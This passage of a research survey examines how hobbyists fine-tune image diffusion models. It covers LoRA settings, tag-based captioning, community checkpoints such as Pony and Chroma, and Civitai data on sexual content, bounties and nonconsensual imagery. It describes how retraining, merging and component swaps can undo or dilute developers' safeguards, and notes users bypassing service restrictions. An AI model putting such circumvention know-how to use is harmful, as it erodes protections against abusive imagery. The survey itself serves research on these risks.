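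Other guides mostly recommend similar numbers. Amazon Web Services recommends 20 to 50 pictures of the subject for training FLUX.2 Klein, and Black Forest Labs suggests 15 to 20 for graphic styles. In *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit*, NVIDIA recommends only 5 to 10 per concept, which is close to the 3 to 5 used in the original DreamBooth experiments.

The default in the AWS instructions is 1,500 steps. At one picture per step, training on a set of 20 to 50 uses each picture 30 to 75 times, compared with about 250 times in a DreamBooth run. If people follow the guides, the typical hobbyist run therefore has more variety and less repetition than the DreamBooth run. Uploaders' own statements are weak evidence of typical practice, since those who describe their data may well be the ones who prepared it carefully.

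### Who writes the captions

Writing a caption for every picture is tedious, so many people use an auto-tagger. Wagner and Cetinic tried to find out which ones they use by extracting caption text, where they could, from the files of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. They compared this text with words characteristic of two kinds of auto-tagger. They classed models with fewer than five matches as unknown, which left about 11,000 models.

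More than 70% matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board whose users label pictures in great detail. Several auto-taggers trained on those labels produce short lists such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Only 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which compares a picture with a fixed vocabulary of artists, media and art movements, and produces sentences.

Convenience is one reason for Danbooru's lead. Wagner and Cetinic note that popular training tools include Danbooru-based taggers. Akegarasu's *LoRA-scripts*, a graphical interface for sd-scripts, bundles one such tagger with an editor for correcting its tags. But a match with Danbooru's vocabulary doesn't show that a tagger wrote the captions, because the count also includes people who type "1girl, solo" by hand.

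Danbooru has many sexually explicit terms and comparatively few for nature or art history. CLIP Interrogator's vocabulary has no explicitly sexual terms. These differences affect what an adapter learns, because the trigger word picks up only what the captions leave out.

The same training pictures could produce adapters that behave differently depending on the captions. Suppose half the pictures show a character nude. If a Danbooru-based tagger labels the nudity, the adapter learns it as a separate concept and produces it mainly when the prompt asks for it. If the captions never mention it, the adapter can associate it only with the trigger word or with its output as a whole, and may then produce it in response to an innocent prompt. Wagner and Cetinic didn't test this, but it follows from how caption training works. A tester who prompts only in ordinary English may therefore also underestimate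 what an adapter can produce if it learned its content under Danbooru tags.

About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag that Wagner and Cetinic classed as sexual. About 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had the tag "rape". Hawkins and colleagues, who relied mainly on the models' titles, classed only 3% to 5% of the Civitai LoRAs in their sample as sexual.

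Much of that gap comes from the definitions. Wagner and Cetinic counted an adapter if a single picture had a single sexual tag, and auto-taggers make mistakes. The 62 "breasts" tags in the header of the adapter for the character in Japanese dress don't prove that any of the pictures is explicit. Their sample also consists of the most popular models, so half is too high an estimate of the share of adapters meant for making sexual images. The figure is better evidence that sexual material, or at least sexual vocabulary, is common in the training data of adapters whose titles don't mention it.

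Even among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru-derived tags. The makers of these models had described photographs, mostly of women, with tags that an anime community developed for drawings.

### How far defaults explain the pattern

Training programs come with example settings, and many users start from those. Ostris tells people who want to train FLUX to copy, rename and edit an example file. The sd-scripts guide, *How to Use the SDXL LoRA Training Script sdxl_train_network.py*, gives a complete command to adapt. Hosted services provide a form with settings already filled in. SeaArt's guide to its online trainer, *SDXL LoRA Setting Introduction*, suggests a learning rate for characters and advises leaving the text encoder's setting at its default.

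| Trainer | Rank | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| sd-scripts, if the user sets no rank | 4 | – | – |
| sd-scripts, example for Stable Diffusion 1.x | 16 | 0.0001 | – |
| sd-scripts, example for SDXL | 32 | 0.0001 | – |
| AI Toolkit, example for FLUX.1 | 16 | – | 500–4,000 suggested |
| AWS, FLUX.2 Klein | 16 | – | 1,500 |
| SeaArt, SDXL characters | – | 0.0002 | – |
| NVIDIA, FLUX.2 Klein | 256 | – | 1,000 |

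The three most common ranks in the survey are 16, 4 and 32, which together account for about 80% of the adapters whose rank is known. A user can get each of them by accepting default settings. The best sign that defaults explain their popularity is the rarity of rank 8. Only 3.3% of adapters have it, although it is a sensible setting and should be about as popular as 4 and 16 if people chose the rank to suit their subject or graphics card.

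This evidence is still circumstantial, because Africa and colleagues don't report the ranks by program, and tutorials may spread the same numbers. But it suggests that most users never think about rank. Rank 16 is therefore a fairly safe choice for a tester, at least for FLUX. NVIDIA's 256 looks like an outlier, and Black Forest Labs describes ranks above 128 as beyond the standard range.

Rank alone doesn't determine how strongly an adapter changes the model. Most trainers also multiply the change by a factor that depends on a setting called alpha:

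W' = W + (α/r)BA

AI Toolkit's FLUX example sets both α and r to 16, so the factor α/r is 1. The SDXL example for sd-scripts sets α to 16 and r to 32, so the factor is 0.5. If an sd-scripts user sets r to 16 but doesn't set α, α defaults to 1 and the factor is 1/16. With the optimisers these programs normally use, the same learning rate then changes the model about sixteen times less in the first steps than it would with AI Toolkit's settings. Africa and colleagues don't report α, so two adapters that look identical in their survey may have been trained very differently.

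Defaults explain less about the number of steps. The top of AI Toolkit's suggested range is eight times the bottom, and Black Forest Labs alone recommends 1,500 to 2,500 steps for a style in its general guide but 7,000 for photorealistic styles in a worked example. Defaults also don't fully explain text-encoder training. The sd-scripts programs train the text encoder unless the user turns this off, yet half of the detailed headers record it as off. If Software A is sd-scripts, thousands of people turned it off themselves or followed a guide that turned it off.

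And no program supplies the pictures. The choice of subject, which probably matters most for safety, is entirely the user's.

### Who is missing

79% of the surveyed adapters have no detailed recipe. Whether a file has one depends mostly on the program that made it, so the adapters with recipes are not a random sample. The figures for rare trigger words, regularisation and text-encoder training describe the users of Software A, and there is no good reason to think everyone else trains the same way.

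The caption analysis has the same weakness, and probably exaggerates the role of anime as a result. It covers only adapters made with programs that save captions, probably sd-scripts and its relatives, which hobbyists have long used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pony. AI Toolkit's graphical interface supported neither Stable Diffusion 1.5 nor SDXL until June 2025. If AI Toolkit's files contain no captions, the count omits most FLUX adapters, including a great many of real people. Danbooru tags may be much rarer in the captions of those adapters.

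Neither study can describe the many additional training runs done on hosted services. Ostris's *flux-dev-lora-trainer*, a version of AI Toolkit hosted by the company Replicate, has been run 413,800 times, more than the number of LoRAs in ImageGem and the Institute's survey combined. Some of those runs will have failed or been repeats, but each successful one produced an adapter. Nobody has counted how many of those adapters became public.

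Finally, some people remove the header on purpose. An artist may want to keep their training settings private, and someone who trained on stolen or abusive pictures has a much stronger motive, since the captions could describe those pictures. Files with full headers therefore come disproportionately from people who had no reason to remove the header or didn't know it was there. The second group may be large, given how many popular adapters on Civitai still carried captions that their uploaders were unlikely to have published on the adapter's page.

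## Model cards and technical reports: the community checkpoints beneath the adapters

Adapters often modify a checkpoint that a community group has already retrained heavily. Pony, for example, was the base model for nearly a third of the Civitai LoRAs that Guo and colleagues collected. The makers of such checkpoints usually publish a model card, which describes the model and how to use it, and occasionally a technical report. Most of what follows comes from these documents. The makers reported the figures themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

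### Training on millions of pictures

The table compares five community checkpoints. The details come from the web page *Pony Diffusion V6* (PurpleSmartAI), the technical report *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024), and the model cards *Animagine XL 4.0* (Cagliostro Research Lab, 2025), *Chroma* (lodestones) and *Anima* (CircleStone Labs).

| Checkpoint | Base model | Training pictures | Captions | Licence |
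|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Diffusion V6 | SDXL | 2.6 million | Tags, plus sentences for about half | Modified Fair AI Public License |
| Illustrious v0.1 | SDXL | 7.5 million | Tags | Non-commercial, no closed-source derivatives |
| Animagine XL 4.0 | SDXL | 8.4 million | Tags | OpenRAIL++-M |
| Chroma | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 million | – | Apache 2.0 |
| Anima | Cosmos-Predict2 (NVIDIA) | Several million anime, 800,000 other | Tags and sentences | Non-commercial |

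These sizes are normal for the field. Park and colleagues report that the training sets of five rival anime checkpoints built on SDXL range from 2.1 to 8.4 million images.

Illustrious was trained on a far larger scale than a hobbyist's LoRA. Onoma AI Research trained the first version on 7.5 million pictures from Danbooru, going through the full set 20 times, or 150 million training examples counting repeats. A LoRA run of 1,500 steps, at one picture per step, uses 1,500 examples, all drawn from a few dozen pictures. Later versions of Illustrious used more pictures and fewer passes, and version 2.0 was trained on 20 million pictures, with two passes.

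Cagliostro Research Lab trained Animagine on seven H100s, a type of data-centre graphics card, for about 2,650 GPU hours, or roughly 16 days if all seven ran continuously. Chroma had taken more than 6,000 H100 hours when lodestones wrote the model card, and training was still under way. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour per H100, those 6,000 hours would cost $12,000 to $18,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company.

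Companies support some of this work. In the card for the finished model, *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones thanks an anonymous donor for funding the training run and Fictional.ai for further support. Fictional.ai is the AI character platform of PurpleSmartAI, the maker of Pony, and it runs both Pony and Chroma. RunPod provided the computing power to caption the pictures for Pony's successor.

Illustrious and Animagine both changed SDXL's text encoders as well as its image network. Adapters trained on either model therefore inherit text encoders that process prompts differently from SDXL's, even if the adapter maker doesn't train them. Park and colleagues advise against further training of Illustrious's text encoder without a large dataset, because the model could lose what it has learned. Text encoder training is nonetheless common among adapters with detailed headers.

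The checkpoints also help explain why so many adapters have Danbooru tags in their training captions. Cagliostro Research Lab warns that Animagine may not respond well to ordinary sentences, so someone who trains an adapter for it has good reason to write captions in tags too. Hugging Face counted 281,435 downloads of Animagine XL 4.0 in one month.

### What the makers removed and what they put back

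AstraliteHeart, PurpleSmartAI's founder, chose Pony V6's 2.6 million training pictures from about 10 million, ranking them by personal taste. *Pony Diffusion V6* reports roughly equal numbers of safe, questionable and explicit pictures, so about 870,000 would be explicit. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, however, AstraliteHeart puts the safe-for-work share at over 50%. Both statements can be true only if "safe for work" includes some of the questionable pictures. Either way, explicit material was a deliberate and large part of the training data.

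PurpleSmartAI filtered explicit pictures of underage characters out of its training data and honoured artists' opt-out requests. The page doesn't explain how the filter worked or how much it missed. Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave explicit pictures of adults and non-explicit pictures of underage characters in the data. Image models often combine things they learned separately, so the filter makes abusive output less likely but can't rule it out.

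The company also deleted artists' names from the captions. AstraliteHeart wanted Pony to encourage creativity rather than copy other people's styles, but admitted that removing the names put the model at a disadvantage, since they are a powerful way to control style and quality. Users soon compensated with adapters. AstraliteHeart mentions one "exceptionally popular" collection of style LoRAs, and in January 2025 the second most downloaded adapter on Civitai was "Not Artists Styles for Pony Diffusion", with 520,245 downloads in Wagner and Cetinic's list. So a restriction in a checkpoint can create demand for adapters that work around it.

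Park and colleagues at Onoma came to the opposite conclusion about artists' names, also on ethical grounds. They argue that hiding the names lets people generate an artist's style without giving credit, so they kept the names in the captions. They also kept nearly all the pictures. The filtering they describe in detail is technical, such as dropping images that are very small or have extreme aspect ratios. They left in comics and low-quality drawings, which many others remove, so that the model would learn a wider range.

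For Pony V7, PurpleSmartAI again removed artists' names and used equal shares of safe, questionable and explicit pictures. The model card, *Pony V7*, puts the training set at about 10 million pictures, while the company's web page, also titled *Pony V7*, puts it at about 8.5 million. The card also describes the filtered material more vaguely than before, as "inappropriate explicit content" instead of explicit content involving underage characters. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the new wording covers more or less than the old.

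Chroma is the clearest case of a community restoring something that an official model lacked. In the earlier card, lodestones describes the goal as a "fully uncensored" model, "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts" to FLUX.1-schnell. The card doesn't say whether Black Forest Labs left these concepts out on purpose. But if a developer's safeguard is to withhold certain pictures from training, others can undo it this way. The cost of doing so is a poor guide to how long the safeguard will last, because only one group has to pay it before everyone else can download the result for free.

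### Rating tags as a safety measure

Most of these makers label explicit pictures instead of removing them. Animagine and Anima accept the tags "safe", "sensitive", "nsfw" and "explicit", and Pony V6 has three similar ones. Adding "safe" to the prompt steers the model away from explicit pictures.

This works only if the labels reliably appear in the captions during training. Training programs often drop some tags from each caption at random, which helps the model handle short prompts. Park and colleagues found that this occasionally led to unrequested provocative pictures. The model probably learns to associate the explicit content with the remaining tags, as it would with a trigger word. Onoma therefore never dropped the tags that label explicit content. Park and colleagues report that users can then effectively prevent inappropriate pictures by leaving those tags out of the prompt, but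 they give no measurements.

Onoma also released "GUIDED" versions of Illustrious, which use a form of concept erasure to control provocative output. The technical report has no test results for these either, although the relevant section has "Red-Teaming" in its title. For the other versions, the report suggests putting the rating "general" in the prompt.

CircleStone Labs is more open about the limits of tags. In Anima's model card, it warns that the model may produce unwanted content, especially if the prompt is short, and recommends safety tags and a detailed description. This advice is useful to someone who wants a harmless picture, but it does not stop anyone from requesting an explicit one, because the same system includes a tag for explicit content.

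Rating tags may also become less reliable when people train on top of the checkpoint. Someone who trains an adapter on explicit pictures and leaves the rating out of the captions could weaken the link between the tag and the content. None of these documents includes a test of this.

In the card for the finished Chroma model, lodestones states that the model has no specific safety filter, that it may generate harmful or explicit content, and that users are responsible for what they do with it. The card encourages developers to add their own safeguards.

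### Licences

The terms that the makers add mostly protect their income. The changes to Pony V6's licence ban anyone from running the model, or any merge that includes it, on a website that makes money. The *Pony V7* card allows most commercial use, but not by companies with over $1 million in revenue or by services that generate pictures for others. It explicitly permits Civitai and Hugging Face to offer such services. CircleStone Labs bans most commercial use of Anima, but lets people sell the pictures they make with it and lets individuals sell their own modified versions of the weights.

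Animagine keeps the original SDXL licence, including its ban on illegal and harmful uses. Chroma's Apache licence lets anyone use, modify and build on the model.

Licences also affect which official models the community retrains. AstraliteHeart hoped to build Pony V7 on Stable Diffusion 3 but didn't know whether the weights would be available. A later post, *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, announced that V7 would use the AuraFlow model instead, partly because its Apache licence suited PurpleSmartAI's plans to make money.

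### Newer base models

Size is another constraint. *Z-Image* (2025), from Alibaba's Z-Image team, describes Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Hunyuan-Image-3.0, which have 20 to 80 billion parameters each, as impractical to fine-tune on consumer hardware. The team was promoting its own 6-billion-parameter model, but the difference in size is real. It also released an undistilled version of the model for developers to build on. Distillation trains a model to need far fewer rounds of denoising, which makes it faster but usually makes its images less varied.

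Community developers have also retrained FLUX.2 Klein, a smaller FLUX.2 model from Black Forest Labs. On 1 July 2026 the developer wikeeyang released a full fine-tune of the 9-billion-parameter model, aimed mainly at photorealism, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2* (2026). Chroma's developer, LodestoneRock, lists two newer models on Hugging Face, Zeta-Chroma and Chroma2-Kaleidoscope.

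Anima is the best documented of the newer checkpoints and has only 2 billion parameters. CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org built it from an NVIDIA model that had attracted much less hobbyist attention than Stable Diffusion or FLUX. They added paintings and other artwork from two non-anime collections after removing the photographs, and they used no AI-generated pictures. The anime data runs to September 2025.

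ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) reports that Anima had three versions by July 2026. Anima-Base is the plain model, Anima-Aesthetic has a more polished default style, and Anima-Turbo is a fast distilled version. CircleStone Labs tells users to train LoRAs on Base but recommends starting with Turbo to generate images. If users follow this advice, their adapters will routinely run on a different checkpoint from the one they were trained on.

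The card also recommends starting a rank-32 LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, a fifth of the 0.0001 in many other guides, because the model has already learned a very wide range of visual concepts. An adapter for a checkpoint like this may only have to bring out something the checkpoint can already draw, whereas the same adapter for an official release might have to teach it from scratch.

### Merges and missing ancestors

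Community checkpoints are often trained from other community checkpoints. For example, a team called ChenkinNoob retrained version 1.1 of NoobAI-XL, an anime model from Laxhar Lab, with Danbooru pictures up to 23 November 2025 and released the result under the same licence. ChenkinNoob is independent of Laxhar Lab, so Laxhar Lab had no control over the retraining, whatever it had decided about its own data. AstraliteHeart, who made Pony V6, similarly wrote that some uses of the model and its derivatives "diverge from my initial vision".

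Merging makes ancestry harder to follow. Makers of photorealistic checkpoints commonly combine several existing ones and often don't list them all. In the simplest kind of merge, the program takes a weighted average of two parents:

W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

where λ is the first parent's share. Suppose a developer protected a model by adding a small change E to its weights. One parent still has E, but the other has lost it through later training. An equal merge keeps E/2. If someone merges the result equally with another unprotected checkpoint, E/4 remains, and a third such merge leaves E/8. Half of the change doesn't necessarily give half of the protection, and might give almost all of it or none. But the protection can fade without anyone intending to remove it, or even knowing that it was there.

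Some merges are more complicated. The developer wikeeyang describes Z-Image-Turbo-Art as a "layered fusion" of Z-Image and its fast version, followed by quick fine-tuning. The description, reposted in *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V1, Qwen-Image-2512-Turbo-LoRA-2-Steps & Z-Image-Turbo-Art Released*, identifies both parent models but not how much of each went into which layer. CircleStone Labs fine-tuned Anima-Aesthetic on high-quality pictures, then merged in LoRAs for style and stability. It also offers a version without the LoRAs.

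A maker can also replace part of the model. FLUX.1-schnell uses 3.3 billion of its 12 billion parameters mainly to track how much noise is left in the picture. lodestones found that a component with 250 million parameters could do the same job, and swapped it in within a day on one consumer graphics card. Nothing indicates that this part of FLUX contained a safeguard, but the swap would have removed any safeguard that was there.

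Averaged weights contain no list of the checkpoints that went into them. The file's header can hold such a list, but only if the merging program or the maker puts it there. Hugging Face displays a family tree for each model, but builds it from a field that the uploader fills in. This field was empty on Anima's official page when a user opened the discussion *Add base_model metadata (nvidia/Cosmos-Predict2-2B-Text2Image)*, so Anima didn't appear in any model's tree. The person who replied questioned whether it belonged in one, since Anima has a different text encoder and won't run with code written for the NVIDIA model. Counting descendants from these trees will therefore give too low a number, and may leave out some of the most heavily modified models.

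Researchers and model makers can disagree about which base model even a famous checkpoint comes from. Wagner and Cetinic describe most of Civitai's ten most popular checkpoints as derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. They make an exception for Pony Diffusion, although its maker calls Pony V6 an SDXL fine-tune.

An adapter can work on a newer checkpoint than the one it was made for. Park and colleagues found that a character LoRA trained on the first version of Illustrious still worked on version 2.0, even though Onoma had trained that version on a larger dataset with a different style of caption. This was only one adapter, but ComfyUI Wiki also lists better LoRA compatibility among the improvements in wikeeyang's new FLUX.2 Klein checkpoint, so checkpoint makers evidently expect people to reuse their old adapters.

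## Published images, paid requests and interviews: what users want and do

Model pages, adapter files and model cards describe tools, but people often use tools in ways their makers never planned. To learn what users want and do, researchers have studied published images, paid requests and interviews. Much of this evidence concerns sexual content, partly because several researchers set out to study it.

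### Where the explicit pictures come from

For *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected records of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images shared on Civitai by 15 December 2023. The image records include the model used, so the researchers could link images to models. They could also use two flags that Civitai attaches to models, one for NSFW content and one for real people.

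| Models on Civitai, December 2023 | Share of models | Posted images per model | Downloads per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged NSFW | 8.75% | 36 | 3,843 |
| Not flagged NSFW | 91.25% | 24 | 1,156 |
| Flagged as a real person | 15.53% | 11 | 582 |
| Not flagged as a real person | 84.47% | 28 | 1,539 |

The average NSFW model had 3.3 times as many downloads as other models. The average real-person model had far fewer downloads than the rest, a pattern Hawkins and colleagues also found a year later.

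Models flagged as NSFW nevertheless made only 11.6% of the NSFW pictures, mainly because they made only 9.5% of all pictures. A picture from a flagged model was about 1.2 times as likely to be NSFW as the average picture, so the flag does little to predict what people make with a model. If Wei and colleagues identified NSFW pictures by their tags here, 72% of all pictures qualify, and the ratio could not have exceeded 1.4 even if every picture from a flagged model were NSFW.

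The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 37%, because it covers only the NSFW pictures that came from an unflagged model and had a prompt that OpenAI's text moderation tool classed as explicit. Another 51% of the NSFW pictures came from an unflagged model without a prompt that the tool classed as explicit.

Some of these users may not have asked for nudity, since popular checkpoints often generate nude women unprompted. The moderation tool may also have missed some explicit prompts. Wei and colleagues had prompts for only 56% of the images and don't explain how they treated the rest, so the share of deliberate requests could be well above 37%.

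Wei and colleagues also used ChatGPT to sort the 500 most common tags into themes, but these results are much less reliable than the flags. The deepfake theme covers 33% of the images, but its tags include "realistic", which fits any photorealistic picture of an invented person. Only 5.5% of the images came from a model that Civitai had flagged as depicting a real person. The NSFW tags include "sexy attire" and "breasts", which helps explain why 72% of the images counted as NSFW.

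Of the 52,546 users who had posted images, only 7,399 (14%) had also shared a model. Some of the others may have trained adapters privately, but most were presumably using other people's. The person who wrote the prompt is therefore usually not the person who chose the training pictures.

Posted pictures are a particularly poor record of how people use models of real people, because Civitai's ban on explicit pictures of real people gave anyone who made them good reason not to post them there. Civitai labelled as NSFW about 10% of the posted pictures made with models of actresses, 3% for actors and 16% for streamers, but these percentages don't show that the other uses were mostly harmless.

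### The rise in explicit pictures, 2023–2024

*Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) collected 6.5 million images that users posted on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024. The share rated above PG-13 (R, X or XXX) rose from 55% to 73% in those seven months. Not all of these images are sexual, because the R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity.

Users posted about 182,000 pictures rated PG or PG-13 in October 2023 and 502,000 in April 2024. Over the same period, the number with higher ratings grew sixfold, from 224,000 to 1.35 million.

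Wagner and Cetinic later extended the series to 40.6 million images and two full years, and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. In their analysis of gender, they count everything above PG as NSFW, including revealing clothes and light gore. If they used the same definition for the trend, the 80% includes many images that *Civiverse* would have counted as safe.

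The ratings also contain errors. Civitai assigns them with Amazon's Rekognition software, other automatic classifiers and some manual review. Wagner and Cetinic cite research showing that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. In a sample of 29,073 figures from Civitai's images, women outnumbered men by about six to one, so this bias probably inflates the overall NSFW share.

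Nobody has measured by how much, but Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) made a useful comparison in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool on pictures attached to 4,704 paid requests on Civitai, and it agreed with Civitai's ratings on whether a request was NSFW in 77% of cases. Agreement rose to 84% when they treated R-rated pictures as safe, so a good part of the disagreement is about the mildest pictures that Civitai classes as NSFW.

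A constant bias cannot explain the share's rise from 41% to 80%. A change in how Civitai rated pictures could explain some of it, especially the jump in *Civiverse* from 65% to 73% between March and April 2024. But the share had risen in four of the previous five months, so a single change is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

This rise is only in what people post, however, and they post very little of what they make. Users created about 600 million images and videos on Civitai in 2024. The 40.6 million posted images cover two years and include pictures made elsewhere. Even if every posted image had been made on the site in 2024, users would have posted only about 7% of that year's output.

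The NSFW share of all the images people generate could be higher or lower than 80%, because people choose which ones to post. Wei and colleagues found that NSFW images got 1.6 times as many favourites as other images and 1.5 times as much in tips, which rewards users for posting them. But some people who make explicit images will want to keep them private.

Civitai also attracts an unusual group of users. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules against sexual content, so people who want it may turn to open models. The study by Wei and colleagues supports this. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Civitai's prompts an average NSFW score of 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.007 for prompts from Midjourney and 0.005 for those from a Discord server where people used Stable Diffusion.

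These image figures end before Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May, so the 80% figure may not reflect the current share. Wang and colleagues found that the number of new Civitai models for restricted uses barely changed after the April rules, from 451 that month to 446 in May. The rules did not quickly reduce the supply of such models, but these counts don't show whether the published images changed.

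### What people pay for

Civitai users can also post a public request, called a bounty, for something they want someone else to make. The requester describes the item, usually attaches example pictures, and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties, dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Requesters had awarded 84% of them by the time of collection.

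About 62% of the bounties asked for a LoRA and 30% for finished images. Most requesters therefore wanted a tool they could reuse and that others might also be able to use.

Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of all bounties as NSFW. The share was 47% among bounties for LoRAs, 49% for images, 56% for complete models and 69% for videos. The weekly NSFW share grew over the period and exceeded half by September 2024. Fictional characters were the next largest theme, at 30%.

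The 48% figure depends on a broad definition of NSFW. Ghosh and colleagues counted a bounty as NSFW if even one example picture was rated R or above, or if the text asked for such content. Only 17% of the bounties had an example rated XXX. A bounty for a LoRA of a game character would count toward the 48% if one attached picture showed partial nudity, even if the nudity was incidental.

NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, so money gave makers little reason to prefer sexual requests. The whole market moved about $27,300 in over 15 months. Civitai earned roughly 67 cents per LoRA from on-site training in 2024, and at that rate $6 would pay for about nine training runs, but not for much of the maker's time. Some requesters also mentioned making extra payments outside the system, so the true amounts are higher.

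Users asked for a real person's likeness in only 323 bounties (6.7%), and 289 of those were for women. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Ghosh and colleagues classed 24 of the 323 requests as NSFW.

Real people make up 6.7% of bounties on Civitai, compared with about 15% of adapters. This is partly because Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, although some still appeared afterwards. It is also because people post bounties for what they can't already get, and they don't need to pay for an adapter of a celebrity who already has several free ones.

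Ghosh and colleagues may also have missed some requests, so the count of 24 is best read as a minimum. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find bounties for real people, but the model refused to process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the title and description of bounties that Civitai's ratings marked as NSFW. It could not have recognised a person who appeared in the example pictures but was not mentioned in the text.

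The other 299 requests may not be harmless either. A requester can ask for a LoRA of an actress, attach ordinary portraits, and then use the LoRA with a checkpoint that generates nudity. Ghosh and colleagues say their data cannot show why people made a request or what they did with the result.

Consent is just as hard to establish. In four bounties, the requester said they were the subject or the subject's spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. The claims may all be true, but nobody on the site could check them, and an adapter trained with the subject's permission looks the same as one trained without it.

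People also buy adapters outside the bounty system, which is a small and unusually public part of the trade. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models, mostly of pornography and characters from existing franchises, to a single group of sellers. The group's online order form listed prices for 649 characters and art styles, and a separate document displayed 914 completed commissions, nearly a third as many as all the LoRA requests in the bounty study. Another maker had over 3,000 recorded payments on a page selling LoRAs and pictures.

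### What the makers say

Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and averaged 73 minutes. Participants were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, referrals and large online communities, and most came from one of those communities. The researchers worked only with communities that prohibit sharing sexual content made without the subject's consent.

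Of the 28 participants, 22 made visual content, 17 made text, and four took commissions. Sixteen had built their own process for making pictures, typically combining an open-weight model with LoRAs and prompts, and sometimes editing the results by hand. Some ran it on their own computers and others in the cloud. Seven used ready-made applications, either specialised ones or general services whose restrictions they had bypassed.

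Many participants wanted sexual material they couldn't easily find, such as images of a particular kink or a side character from a series. One said finding exactly the right picture used to take months. Others wanted to explore their gender or sexuality in private. One participant described a group of gay users who found that existing tools worked for breasts but not for male anatomy, and set out to fix this.

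Creative and technical reasons were common too. A disabled artist who used to depend on volunteers could now make sexual art alone. Several participants enjoyed the difficulty of the task. One sometimes got so absorbed in the technical side that they forgot about the sex. Another said they were trying less to satisfy themselves than to make the most realistic picture possible. That participant had also trained a model on extremely violent pictures, because they liked making things that other people had trouble making.

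Some participants were motivated by money, mostly as a side income or to cover costs. Community was another motive. One participant, who wanted to train a model on a character of their own, joined sexual-content groups because the most skilled people they could find were there. Others objected to AI companies' restrictions and saw their work as a protest.

These accounts are good evidence of the range of motives, but they don't show how common each one is. The participants were mostly enthusiasts, and Mink and colleagues warn that people who volunteer to discuss a hobby tend to defend it. Someone who downloads one adapter, makes a few pictures and loses interest would be unlikely to take part.

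Three of the 28 disclosed making NCII, which none of the three had mentioned in the screening survey. One had trained a LoRA of a celebrity because they couldn't find one online, and posted it on a public forum. This participant said they had become bored with pornography and wanted to try new things, and also saw the LoRA as a contribution to the community. Later in the interview, they denied having made any such content.

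Another participant had trained a LoRA for a paying client, who supplied a folder of pictures showing someone's face. The participant didn't know who the person was or where the client had found the pictures, and never asked what happened to the LoRA afterwards. The third had used a hosted model instead of an adapter. This participant tested AI systems professionally and claimed to be showing the public how unsafe the systems were, but the posts contained little or no explanation.

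The three participants out of 28 who had created NCII show that a community's rule against it doesn't keep out the people who make it. Their share can't be used to estimate how many makers of AI sexual content create NCII, because the sample is small, the recruitment was not random, and people have strong reasons to conceal it. Two other participants said they had turned down commissions for NCII.

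### Art, games and style imitation

There is less evidence about non-sexual fine-tuning, and much of it comes from individual projects. *BLK-Assist* (2026) describes an artist-led project that trained a LoRA for FLUX.1-dev to produce concept sketches. It used ordinary settings (rank 32, alpha 32, text encoder not trained) and published the method but not the models. *AI-Experiment* (2026) describes a model based on the work of the artist Hans Furer, who made almost one piece a month for 50 years. That is several hundred pictures, far more than the 20 to 50 that guides recommend for a hobbyist's LoRA.

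According to *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), artists now have a recognisable practice of working with small datasets they curate themselves, but few established ways to share the resulting models. If so, hub records will miss much of this work. A company that trains an adapter on its own products has even less reason to upload it.

Paid requests provide some evidence of everyday uses. About half of the bounties were not NSFW, and they included logos, mascots and T-shirt designs as well as fictional characters. Two of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were making art for video games, although both made sexual art. Others used AI pictures as a reference for poses and colours in their own drawings.

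Style imitation is common enough to worry artists, but prompts that name famous artists are a small part of it. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues looked for people's names in Civitai prompts from late 2023 and early 2024. The most popular name, a living digital illustrator's, appeared in about 1.1% of prompts in November and December 2023. The ten most popular artists together accounted for at most 3.6% of prompts in those months, and less in the other periods.

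Whether naming an artist in a prompt works also depends on the model. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) reports that artists' names often have little or no effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, possibly because the developers filtered the training data. Users who want a particular artist's style from these models have to describe it in other words or use an adapter. The number of artists' names in prompts could therefore fall even if people imitated artists as often as before.

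### Topic, intent and use

An adapter's topic is what it has learned to reproduce, its maker's intent is the reason for training it, and its use is what people generate with it. For the paid LoRA of a stranger, the topic was a face and the maker's intent was to earn money. The client presumably had another purpose, which the maker didn't ask about, and neither motive could be identified from the file.

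The topic is the easiest of the three to study, although uploaders' descriptions can be incomplete or misleading. The hubs' moderation still relies heavily on those descriptions, tags and sample pictures, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*.

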